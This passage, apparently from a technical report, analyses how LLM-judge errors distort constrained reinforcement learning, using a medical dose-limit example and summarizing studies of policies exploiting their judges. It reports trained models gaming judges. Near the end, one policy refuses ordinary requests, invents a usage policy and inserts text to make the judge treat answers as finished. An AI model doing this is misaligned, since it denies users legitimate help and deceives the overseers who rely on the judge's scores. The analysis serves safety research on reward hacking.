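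There is much less evidence on rule violations. Position bias cannot arise when the judge reads a single reply, but the reply's wording clearly affects the verdict. In *COGNIT-Guard*, inserting terms about crime and punishment into neutral enquiries raised the untrained guard's false alarms by 84%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes judges of mathematical answers that accepted a reply containing only a colon. Such symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept 81% of bad answers on average, and GPT-4o to accept 15%.

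There is only weak evidence that judges are more lenient toward violations by models from their own family. Ravikumar's judge, a Claude model, had a net bias of −4 points on both Claude's recommendations and other models'. On the toy catalogue it was slightly stricter with Claude, but that comparison covers only 14 items.

The company can test the judge for length and style bias by having a pharmacist edit replies that contain a dose. If the pharmacist adds two paragraphs of general advice or turns the reply into a list, but keeps the dose the same, the judge's verdict should not change. For their training data, Feng and colleagues instead built pairs with different correct verdicts by changing a permission in the policy or a fact in the record and keeping almost everything else the same.

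### Why several judges share errors

If one judge misses 20% of violations, three judges with independent errors would all miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Real judges don't err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine frontier models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

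k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case in 1,000. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

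Kohli's exact number may not carry over to rule violations, because the judges were deciding whether one sentence implies another, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result on other data, where ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

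For the medical company, shared blind spots are the main concern. Suppose that 15% of violations are doses written in words, that three judges all miss these, and that each independently misses about 6% of the rest. Each judge's miss rate is still 20%, but all three miss the same 15% of violations, instead of the 0.8% they would all miss if their errors were fully independent. Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal this, because they agree on those replies.

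### When people disagree about the rule

People can measure a miss rate only if they know which replies break the rule. The company's rule forbids "a dose for an individual patient". A parent mentions that a child weighs 20 kg, and the assistant replies that the usual amount is 15 mg per kilogram. One pharmacist might call this general information, and another might call it a dose for that child because the parent only has to multiply the two numbers.

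Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 20 state an amount outright and 20 give a formula of this kind. The judge flags 18 of the first group, 2 of the second and none of the rest. The table shows the judge's error rates under each reading of the rule.

| Reading of the rule | True violation rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stated amounts count | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Formulas count too | 4% | 50% | 0% |

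The policy meets the 2% limit on the first reading and is at double the limit on the second, even though the replies and verdicts are the same.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found the same difficulty with a real rulebook. The researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and asked whether 5,000 replies by OpenAI models complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as violations or unclear cases, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. These figures are not error rates, because the study had no human labels to compare the judgments with. The prompts were also written to bring principles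 into conflict, so judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary requests.

They read the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations, not oversights. For instance, one reply used an invented example to explain how banks assess loans. o3 flagged it as financial advice without a disclaimer, while Claude passed it as educational. How the verdicts were combined mattered even more. On the prompts where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' replies failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to object, but 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

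Experts don't always settle such questions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examines the marking of Thai bar exam essays. On three contested marks, the examiners and the AI judges agreed on which citation the candidate had left out, but the marking rules didn't cover such an answer. One examiner marked strictly all three times, two marked generously, and three AI judges chose a mark in between. The AI judges' measured reliability therefore depends on which examiner's reading counts as correct.

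More labels won't resolve a disagreement like this. The company has to decide whether formulas count, write the decision into the rule, and give the same text to the pharmacists and the judge. Feng and colleagues point out a similar choice for agents, where a failed attempt at an operation breaks a rule against attempting it but not a rule against completing it. Until the company decides, it should keep each pharmacist's labels separate and calculate the rates under both readings.

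### How error rates change with the judged model

Even a careful measurement of a judge's error rate applies only to the model that wrote the replies. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to 2,347 mathematical problems, along with questions on general knowledge and logic. Qwen2.5-72B failed to reject 32% of the wrong mathematical answers by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges missed more wrong answers when a stronger model had written them.

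Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or make other visible slips. A stronger model tends to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong answer is convincing. The effect may be smaller for the company's rule, because a stated dose is easier to see than a flaw in a proof. It could be larger for a rule against implied advice to stop a medicine, because a more fluent model can imply such advice more subtly.

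The experiment compared different models rather than one model before and after training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and that nobody has directly measured how far these rates understate the errors a policy can exploit during training. They recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. If training works, the second measurement needs a larger sample. Once the true violation rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, a random sample needs about 11,800 replies to contain 59 violations.

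## Calculating what judge errors do to the limit

A judge's errors are uniform if every violation has the same chance of being missed and every permitted reply has the same chance of being wrongly flagged. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are then enough to calculate the true violation rate that corresponds to any limit. Real judges miss some kinds of violation far more often than others, which can make this calculation wrong by a factor of eight or more.

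### The flag rate under uniform errors

If a share v of replies breaks the rule, the judge flags a share 1 − m of those replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others:

flag rate = (1 − m)v + f(1 − v) = f + (1 − m − f)v

Training holds the flag rate at the limit b. Solving for v gives the violation rate that this limit actually enforces:

v = (b − f) / (1 − m − f)

The medical company's judge has m = 0.20 and f = 0.01, so a 2% flag limit limits the true violation rate to 0.01/0.79, or about 1.27%. This is stricter than the company intended, even though the judge misses one violation in five, because false alarms use up about half of the flag limit. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge flags about 101 of the 127 violations and 99 of the 9,873 permitted replies. To allow a true violation rate of 2%, the company would have to set the flag limit at 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.02, or 2.58%.

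| Miss rate (m) | False-alarm rate (f) | True violation rate under a 2% flag limit | Flag limit that allows 2% true violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.27% | 2.58% |
| 50% | 1% | 2.04% | 1.98% |
| 20% | 2% | 0% | 3.56% |
| 20% | 3% | Limit cannot be met | 4.54% |

The judge in the fourth row misses half of all violations, but it enforces almost exactly the intended limit because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

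When violations are rare, the result depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the miss rate. With 100 labelled violations, the company knows only that the judge's miss rate is between about 13% and 29%, but across that range the enforced violation rate rises only from 1.16% to 1.43%. If the false-alarm rate is 0.8% instead of 1%, the enforced rate is 1.52%, and if it is 1.2%, the enforced rate is 1.02%.

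### What uniform errors do to the multiplier

The factor 1 − m − f is Youden's index, usually written J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a judge that makes no errors and 0 for a judge that flags violations and permitted replies equally often. (Papers in which "positive" means "accepted" arrive at the same number, because the index treats the two error rates alike.)

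Let c be the true cost of a reply, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The judge gives the reply an average cost of f + Jc, so the score that training maximises is, on average,

r − λ(f + Jc − b) = r − λJ(c − (b − f)/J)

The right-hand side is the score under a perfect judge with multiplier λJ and limit (b − f)/J. If J is positive, uniform errors only rescale the multiplier and shift the limit, so the best policy is the same as under a perfect judge with the shifted limit.

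Training corrects for the first change automatically. In the earlier example, the reply that states a dose earns 1.2 more reward than the cautious reply, so under a perfect judge the two replies tie at a multiplier of 1.2. The company's judge gives them average costs of 0.80 and 0.01, so they tie at 1.2/0.79, or about 1.52. The company doesn't need to calculate this value, because the multiplier rises until the flag rate meets the limit. But training doesn't adjust the limit, so the company has to do that by hand, using its measured values of m and f.

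Research on fairness had already produced a similar correction. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that must treat two groups alike when the records of who belongs to which group contain errors. Suppose a lender allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the approval rates of men and women. If 10% of the people recorded as women are men, and 5% of those recorded as men are women, the recorded gap is 85% of the true gap. The lender should therefore limit the recorded gap to 8.5 points. The paper proves that the original and rescaled limits are equivalent, provided that the misrecorded people are typical of their true group. The limit has to be rescaled but not shifted, because it applies to a difference between two rates.

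Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, examined uniform errors in training without a limit, where a verifier simply rewards the answers that it accepts. In their model of the training process, the share p of wrong answers to a prompt changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, drift if it is 0 and take over if it is negative. The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, using rewards that they had flipped at random. Its accuracy on new problems improved when J was above 0 and deteriorated when it was below.

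According to this theory, noise with a positive J changes only how long learning takes. Real runs end before learning is complete, so noise also lowers accuracy. In the same experiments at J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final score was 16.0 when the verifier mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without noise. A cost limit adds another effect, because the penalty stops reducing violations once the flag rate is low enough. Uniform errors then affect where training stops as well as how fast it gets there, unless the developer resets the limit.

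All of this assumes that the multiplier influences the updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several replies to the same prompt and usually divides their scores by the spread within the group. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that this division can cancel the multiplier. On harmful prompts, the study's reward is 1 − p, where p is the judged probability of harm, so a penalty of λp makes the total 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the spread removes the factor 1 + λ. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than in training without a limit, averaging 10.2% with the limit and 8.9% without it. The cancellation would be incomplete for the medical assistant, because its helpfulness reward comes from a separate model, so raising the multiplier would still change the balance between reward and cost within each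 group.

### When false alarms alone exceed the limit

Under uniform errors, the flag rate can't fall below f. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of permitted replies and the limit is 2%, even an assistant that never states a dose will exceed the limit. The multiplier then rises for as long as training continues. In practice, false alarms depend on the reply, so the rising multiplier can also push the policy away from permitted replies that the judge tends to flag.

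Han gives a more general version of this result that doesn't require uniform errors. If the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the true rate equals the limit minus the judge's mean bias, which is the average amount by which it overestimates the cost of the policy's replies. For the medical company, the bias at that point is about +0.73 percentage points, so the true rate is 2% − 0.73% = 1.27%, as before. Otherwise, the multiplier either drops to 0 because the judged cost is already below the limit, or stays at its cap because training can't reach a policy with a low enough judged cost.

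All three outcomes occurred in Han's experiments. The policy was a small model that answers questions about images, with a limit of 10% on harmful help and another of 10% on refusals of harmless requests. Han raised the judged probabilities to a power, both in the penalty and in the comparison with the limit, to change the level of the scores but not their order. Raising them to the power 0.3 turns 0.10 into 0.50, and both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Raising them to the third power turns 0.10 into 0.001, and both multipliers ended at 0. Harm on new adversarial prompts was then 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the unaltered scores, and was no better than without a limit. Because the order of the scores was unchanged, a test of ranking ability would not have distinguished the altered judges from the original.

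Another judge raised too many false alarms without any tampering. It gave replies to harmless requests an average refusal probability of 18%, when the labels showed 2% refusals. This 16-point bias was larger than the 10% limit, so the refusal multiplier kept rising. The resulting pressure to avoid refusals worked against the limit on harmful help. Harm averaged 7.6% in these runs, and 4.8% after Han corrected the level of the scores.

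### Two violations with different miss rates

If the judge's errors were uniform, two measured numbers would be enough to correct for them. The correction fails when the chance of an error depends on the reply.

Suppose the assistant can break the rule in two ways. Violation A is giving a dose in milligrams. It earns a reward of 1, and the judge misses it 10% of the time. Violation B is giving the dose in words. Users find this slightly less helpful, so it earns 0.8, but the judge misses it 90% of the time. A permitted reply earns 0, and the judge never flags it.

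Before training, one in eight violations is a B, so the average miss rate is 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 90% = 20%, the same as in the original example. Under the uniform formula, a 2% flag limit would leave 0.02/0.8 = 2.5% true violations. This would be correct if training reduced A and B by the same proportion, but other policies earn more reward within the same limit.

| Policy | A | B | Flag rate | Average reward | True violation rate |
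|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, scaled down | 2.19% | 0.31% | 2% | 0.024 | 2.5% |
| Only A | 2.22% | 0% | 2% | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| Only B | 0% | 20% | 2% | 0.160 | 20% |

The best policy uses the whole limit for B. Each A adds 0.9 to the judged cost on average and yields about 1.1 units of reward per unit of judged cost, while each B adds only 0.1 and yields 8 units of reward per unit of judged cost. The assistant therefore states a dose in one out of five replies, ten times as often as the company permits, while the flag rate stays at exactly 2%.

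The rising multiplier λ causes this switch. It starts at 0, where the most rewarding reply is A, which gives doses in milligrams and which the judge nearly always catches. A scores 1 − 0.9λ and B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so B overtakes A once λ passes 0.25. The policy then does best by always giving B. The flag rate is then 10%, still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. At λ = 8, B scores 0, the same as a permitted reply, and the policy can meet the limit by giving B 20% of the time. By then A scores −6.2, and the policy has long since stopped giving it.

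Lowering the limit helps only in proportion. A flag limit of 1% would leave 10% true violations, and the company would have to set 0.2% to get down to 2%. To choose that number, it would need to know the miss rate for B. If no kind of violation has a miss rate above m_max, then at least a share 1 − m_max of all violations count towards the limit, and so

v ≤ b / (1 − m_max)

With m_max = 0.9, the bound is 20%, which the policy in the example reaches. If the judge misses some kind of violation every time, the formula gives no bound.

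### Reward per unit of judged cost

The example follows a general rule. Each violation has a ratio, which is its extra reward over the best permitted reply to the same prompt divided by its extra judged cost. The optimal policy starts with the violation that has the highest ratio and works down the list until it reaches the limit. This is the continuous knapsack problem, in which someone fills a sack of limited capacity with powders of different values. The solution is to pack the powder with the highest value per kilogram first and move on to the next only when the first runs out.

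The policy can also run out of prompts where a particular violation is possible. Suppose that only 5% of prompts allow a dose in words. The policy then gives B on all of them, which uses 0.5 percentage points of the 2% limit. The remaining 1.5 points allow A in 1.67% of replies. The true violation rate is 6.7%, well below 20% but more than three times the intended rate.

Training also favors B over A when B's reward is much lower, as long as it is above about 0.11, a ninth of A's. The incentive is weaker near that threshold, though. With a reward of 0.12 for B, the all-B policy earns an average of 0.024, compared with 0.022 for the all-A policy, and a real training run might not respond to so small a difference.

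In a related result from economics, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI training and concludes that some distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than the developer cares about. The paper also argues that the problem grows without bound as AI agents receive more tools. This assumes that the aspects of quality multiply with every combination of tools, while evaluations can grow only in proportion to the number of tools. The general theory doesn't predict how large the distortion will be for a particular judge, because that depends on the rewards and miss rates of the individual violations.

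If the cost leaves nothing out, a limit on it can give a firm guarantee. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulation in which a robot earns reward for each patch of dirt that its sensor no longer detects. The robot can take the dirt to a bin, hide it under a rug, or pick it up and keep it. The cost counts every patch that the robot hides or still carries at the end. In each episode, therefore,

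sensor reward = dirt delivered + cost

A hard cap of K on the cost guarantees that the robot delivers at least its sensor reward minus K. Osei could write a cost with this guarantee because the simulation has only two ways to cheat. If the cost had covered only hidden dirt, the robot could have kept one patch per episode without adding to the cost, since it can carry only one at a time. The medical company's judge leaves a similar gap for doses written in words.

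### A cost that doesn't distinguish between actions

A developer could try to solve the problem by basing the multiplier on the true violation rate. For instance, pharmacists could check a random sample of replies after each update, and the multiplier would rise when they found too many violations. The judge would still decide which replies receive the penalty.

With the two violations above, this would make the policy meet the true limit. The multiplier would again rise to λ = 8, where B and a permitted reply have equal scores, but training would keep reducing violations until the pharmacists found a rate of only 2%. All of the remaining violations would be Bs, so the policy would earn an average reward of 0.016, compared with the 0.020 it could have earned from A at the same violation rate.

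The remedy works only if B has some judged cost, however small. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give an example in which the cost is zero. They train teams of agents inside a learned simulator that predicts reward and cost, and they set the multiplier from the agents' cost in the real environment. In their example, a policy chooses between two actions under a limit of 0.

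| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Score at multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predicted cost of the unsafe action is 0 because the simulator's training data didn't include this rare event. The policy chooses the unsafe action, the measured cost is 1, and the multiplier λ increases by its step size, α. The score of the unsafe action is 1 − λ × 0, which equals 1 for any λ, so the policy doesn't change and each later update has the same result. After a thousand updates, λ is 1,000α higher and the policy is still unsafe.

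If the predicted cost had also set the multiplier, as in ordinary training with a judge, the failure would have gone unnoticed, because the multiplier would have stayed at 0 and the reported cost would have met the limit exactly. Measuring the cost reveals the problem but gives the policy no information about which action to avoid.

In a real run, a rising multiplier would also increase the penalty for false alarms. Suppose the judge never flags doses written in words but occasionally flags a permitted reply. The pharmacists keep finding doses, so the multiplier keeps rising. Replies with those doses still lose no reward, while each false alarm takes away more reward than the one before.

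Shmueli and Shperberg also prove what a multiplier based on measured cost does guarantee. Over K updates, the average measured cost exceeds the limit by at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (αK)

where λ_0 and λ_K are the multipliers at the start and the end. If the multiplier levels off, this bound shrinks towards zero, so the long-run average meets the limit. In the counterexample, the multiplier grows by α at every step and the bound stays at 1, which is exactly the size of the violation.

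Their analysis separates harmless errors from harmful ones in the same way as the calculations for a judge. Multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive number doesn't change the policy's updates, because their algorithm standardises the cost estimates first. An error that scales costs differently in different situations changes the updates, even if it ranks the actions correctly within each situation. In 17 of 18 runs, their simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred. The shortfall was about a third in two of the settings, a battle game and a simulated robot.

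### Why average error rates fail to predict the outcome

The flag-rate formula holds for any policy, even when errors depend on the reply, as long as m and f describe that policy's replies. In the two-violation example, the miss rate rises from 20% before training to 90% afterwards, so Youden's index falls from 0.8 to 0.1. With the final miss rate, the formula correctly gives a violation rate of 0.02/0.1 = 20%.

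A judge with a lower average miss rate can therefore lead to a worse result. Each judge in this table faces the same starting mix, with seven As for every B, and the same rewards.

| Judge | Misses A | Misses B | Average miss rate before training | True violation rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Second | 10% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 0% | 96% | 12% | 50% |

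The third judge has the best average of the three. But each B counts for only 0.04 toward the limit with this judge, so the policy can give B in half of its replies.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of reversal in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that also accepted wrong answers within a certain range of the right one. When they narrowed the range to allow near misses only above or only below the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. They suggest that errors on one side taught the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently, whereas errors on both sides had at least rewarded answers centred on the right one. They conclude that neither average error rates nor Youden's index can predict how such training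 will end.

Even a judge without an obvious blind spot becomes too lenient when a policy searches for low costs. For example, a judge might score ten wordings of the same dose at 0.8 on average, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.65 on average. With a hundred wordings, it will be about 0.55. A policy that settles on the lowest-scoring wording therefore receives a judged cost well below 0.8, although the judge is unbiased over the whole set. The policy can learn which wording scores lowest only if each wording keeps its score from one update to the next, rather than getting a new random error each time.

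*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in simulated control tasks. The algorithms estimate the future cost of each action and favour actions with low estimates, including those whose cost they have underestimated. The researchers compared these estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes and found that two standard methods consistently underestimated the cost during training. The size of the bias may not carry over to a language-model judge, which assesses finished text instead of forecasting future cost, but the selection effect requires only persistent errors and a policy trained to lower its scores.

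### What the examples assume

The main assumption in the two-violation example is that the policy sometimes produces B, because training can't make a reply more common if it never appears. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability can never appear. Language models give almost every text some probability, so the practical question is whether B appears during the run. If violations make up 10% of the assistant's first replies and one in eight violations is a B, a run of 76,800 replies at those rates would contain about 960 Bs. If B had a probability of one in a million, the chance of it appearing at all in that run would be about 7%.

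A gap in the judge's coverage may therefore do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a preregistered study of programming tests that let some incorrect programs through. Youden's index was positive, and the wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common during training in any of the three model families. In one run, however, close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs. The averages didn't show that these buggy programs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

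The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Most developers penalize the policy's KL distance from the starting model, which measures how far its distribution of replies has moved. Under the best policy, the probability of each reply is then its starting probability times exp((r − λĉ)/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where ĉ is the judged cost and τ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the assistant starts with 90% permitted replies, 8.75% A and 1.25% B. For each value of τ, the table uses the multiplier λ that brings the flag rate to 2%.

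| Weight on KL distance (τ) | A | B | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

A strong penalty prevents most of the shift, and a weak one has little effect. Even in the first row, where differences in reward have almost no influence, the true rate is above the 2.5% that the uniform formula predicts. This is because the cost penalty more quickly removes the violations that the judge can detect, so a larger share of the remaining violations are Bs.

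## What models have done when trained against a faulty judge

In the calculations for the medical assistant, training shifts a policy towards the violations that its judge misses, as long as the policy produces them often enough to learn from them. In four experiments from 2026, researchers trained real language models on a judge's scores and compared those scores with a second measure of quality. In all four, the judge rewarded good answers instead of penalizing rule violations, so a bad answer that it accepted corresponds to a missed violation.

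Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with the weak and the strong judge they had selected for grading medical and scientific answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that score immediately with judges that reason in writing first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added known biases to a judge and recorded when a policy began to exploit them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired two small policies with eight judges of arithmetic, in 12 combinations.

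| Study | Training judge | Policy | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Qwen2.5-7B | Panel of three frontier models |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | The larger model gpt-oss-120b |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with one added bias | Qwen3-4B | The same judge without the bias |
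| Wang | Eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters | Answer key |

### Scores that rise without better answers

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their policy on 300 test prompts every 25 updates. Each time, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three members of the reference panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The true share of wrongly credited criteria may be higher, because the measure excludes criteria that only one or two panel members rejected.

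The weak judge's scores rose sharply and showed no sign of a problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the policy's score peaked after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

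Wang had a more reliable measure of correctness, because the policies solved school arithmetic problems with known answers. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the answer key, and the reward was its estimated probability that the solution was correct. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations.

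These results could also mean that the policies were too small to improve. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges' scores. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Its flat accuracy under the better judges may therefore reflect its own limits, but those limits don't explain the fall to 2%.

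Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent and looked like ordinary work. For one problem, in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The most accurate judge in the study scored this solution 0.82.

Liu and colleagues saw scores diverge on general requests too. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's scores, which range from 0 to 9, then trained policies on the small judges' scores. When the judges gave a score immediately, most policies eventually earned the full 9 from them, but gpt-oss-120b rated the same policies worse and worse. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a penalty on KL distance prevented it.

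### How much a more accurate judge helps

With the strong judge, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits over all of training. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench when its run ended.

Wang's comparison covers more judges. It measures a judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for one that always scores the correct answer higher. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The miss rate here is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, at a cut-off that initially accepts 80% of correct ones.

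| Judge | AUC before training | Miss rate before training | Miss rate in updates 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% |

Even the best judge's miss rate almost tripled. These figures are the direct measurement that Gupta and Joshi found missing, though they cover only small models and one kind of problem. If the medical company's judge got worse by the same factor as the best judge in the table, its miss rate would rise from 20% to nearly 60%.

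Because the judges started with different miss rates, Wang measured how much of the possible increase in miss rate each policy caused. For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is half of the possible 80-point increase. Over the 12 combinations, this depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). More accurate judges tended to be exploited less, but the relationship is loose. Three judges in the table with an AUC of about 0.83 to 0.84 and a starting miss rate of 27% or 28% ended up accepting between 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

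There is less evidence on what determines how quickly a policy exploits its judge. One theory is that the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's matters most, so a judge far more able than its policy should take longer to exploit. In one comparison planned in advance, the pair with the larger gap reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the theory. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the correlation between the judge's AUC and the time to exploitation was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92, so the data don't show that the judge's accuracy determines the speed either. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the same judges and policies appear in several combinations.

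A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to the results of training against it. Liu and colleagues measured how closely their judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. A judge with 14 billion parameters that scored answers without reasoning first reached 87.8, or 89.7 with a rubric for each request, and policies exploited both versions. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached only 85.9, but the policies trained with it earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the same small judge was trained without gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, agreement was almost unchanged at 85.1, but policies exploited it.

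### A second judge that was misled too

Scores from gpt-oss-120b for the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates, then climbed steeply. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the highest-scoring policy, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped answering requests and was getting its high scores by manipulating the judge. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, made up a usage policy that prohibited such essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It also inserted text to make the judge treat the answer as already finished. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

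The judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because earlier policies had used similar ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares two answers. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's answers over those of the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. The policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach this level, so the result also depends on the starting model.

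The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may explain why the same outputs misled both. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, used different instructions and compared answers in pairs. High scores from a reference judge are therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

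For the medical company, an output like this would probably distort the helpfulness reward. A refusal states no dose, so the judge would correctly give it a cost of 0. If the reward model also rated the refusal as helpful, the assistant could meet its cost limit without answering any questions.

### Judge errors and incomplete rules

A judge can apply a rule wrongly, or it can correctly apply a rule that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems. For wrong applications, they collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each error, then sorted the descriptions into three types:

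- **Partial fulfilment (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge is satisfied with some of them. For instance, an answer should list a medicine's side effects and say when to see a doctor, but it only lists the side effects.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits a statement that the answer implies at most.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or an answer on the right topic that doesn't make the required point.

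The proportions were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of these errors without shifting to a new kind. The strong judge thus had the same weaknesses as the weak one, but they showed up less often.

When the rule is a prohibition, such leniency produces false alarms instead of missed violations, so these figures are little help in explaining how a judge overlooks a forbidden dose.

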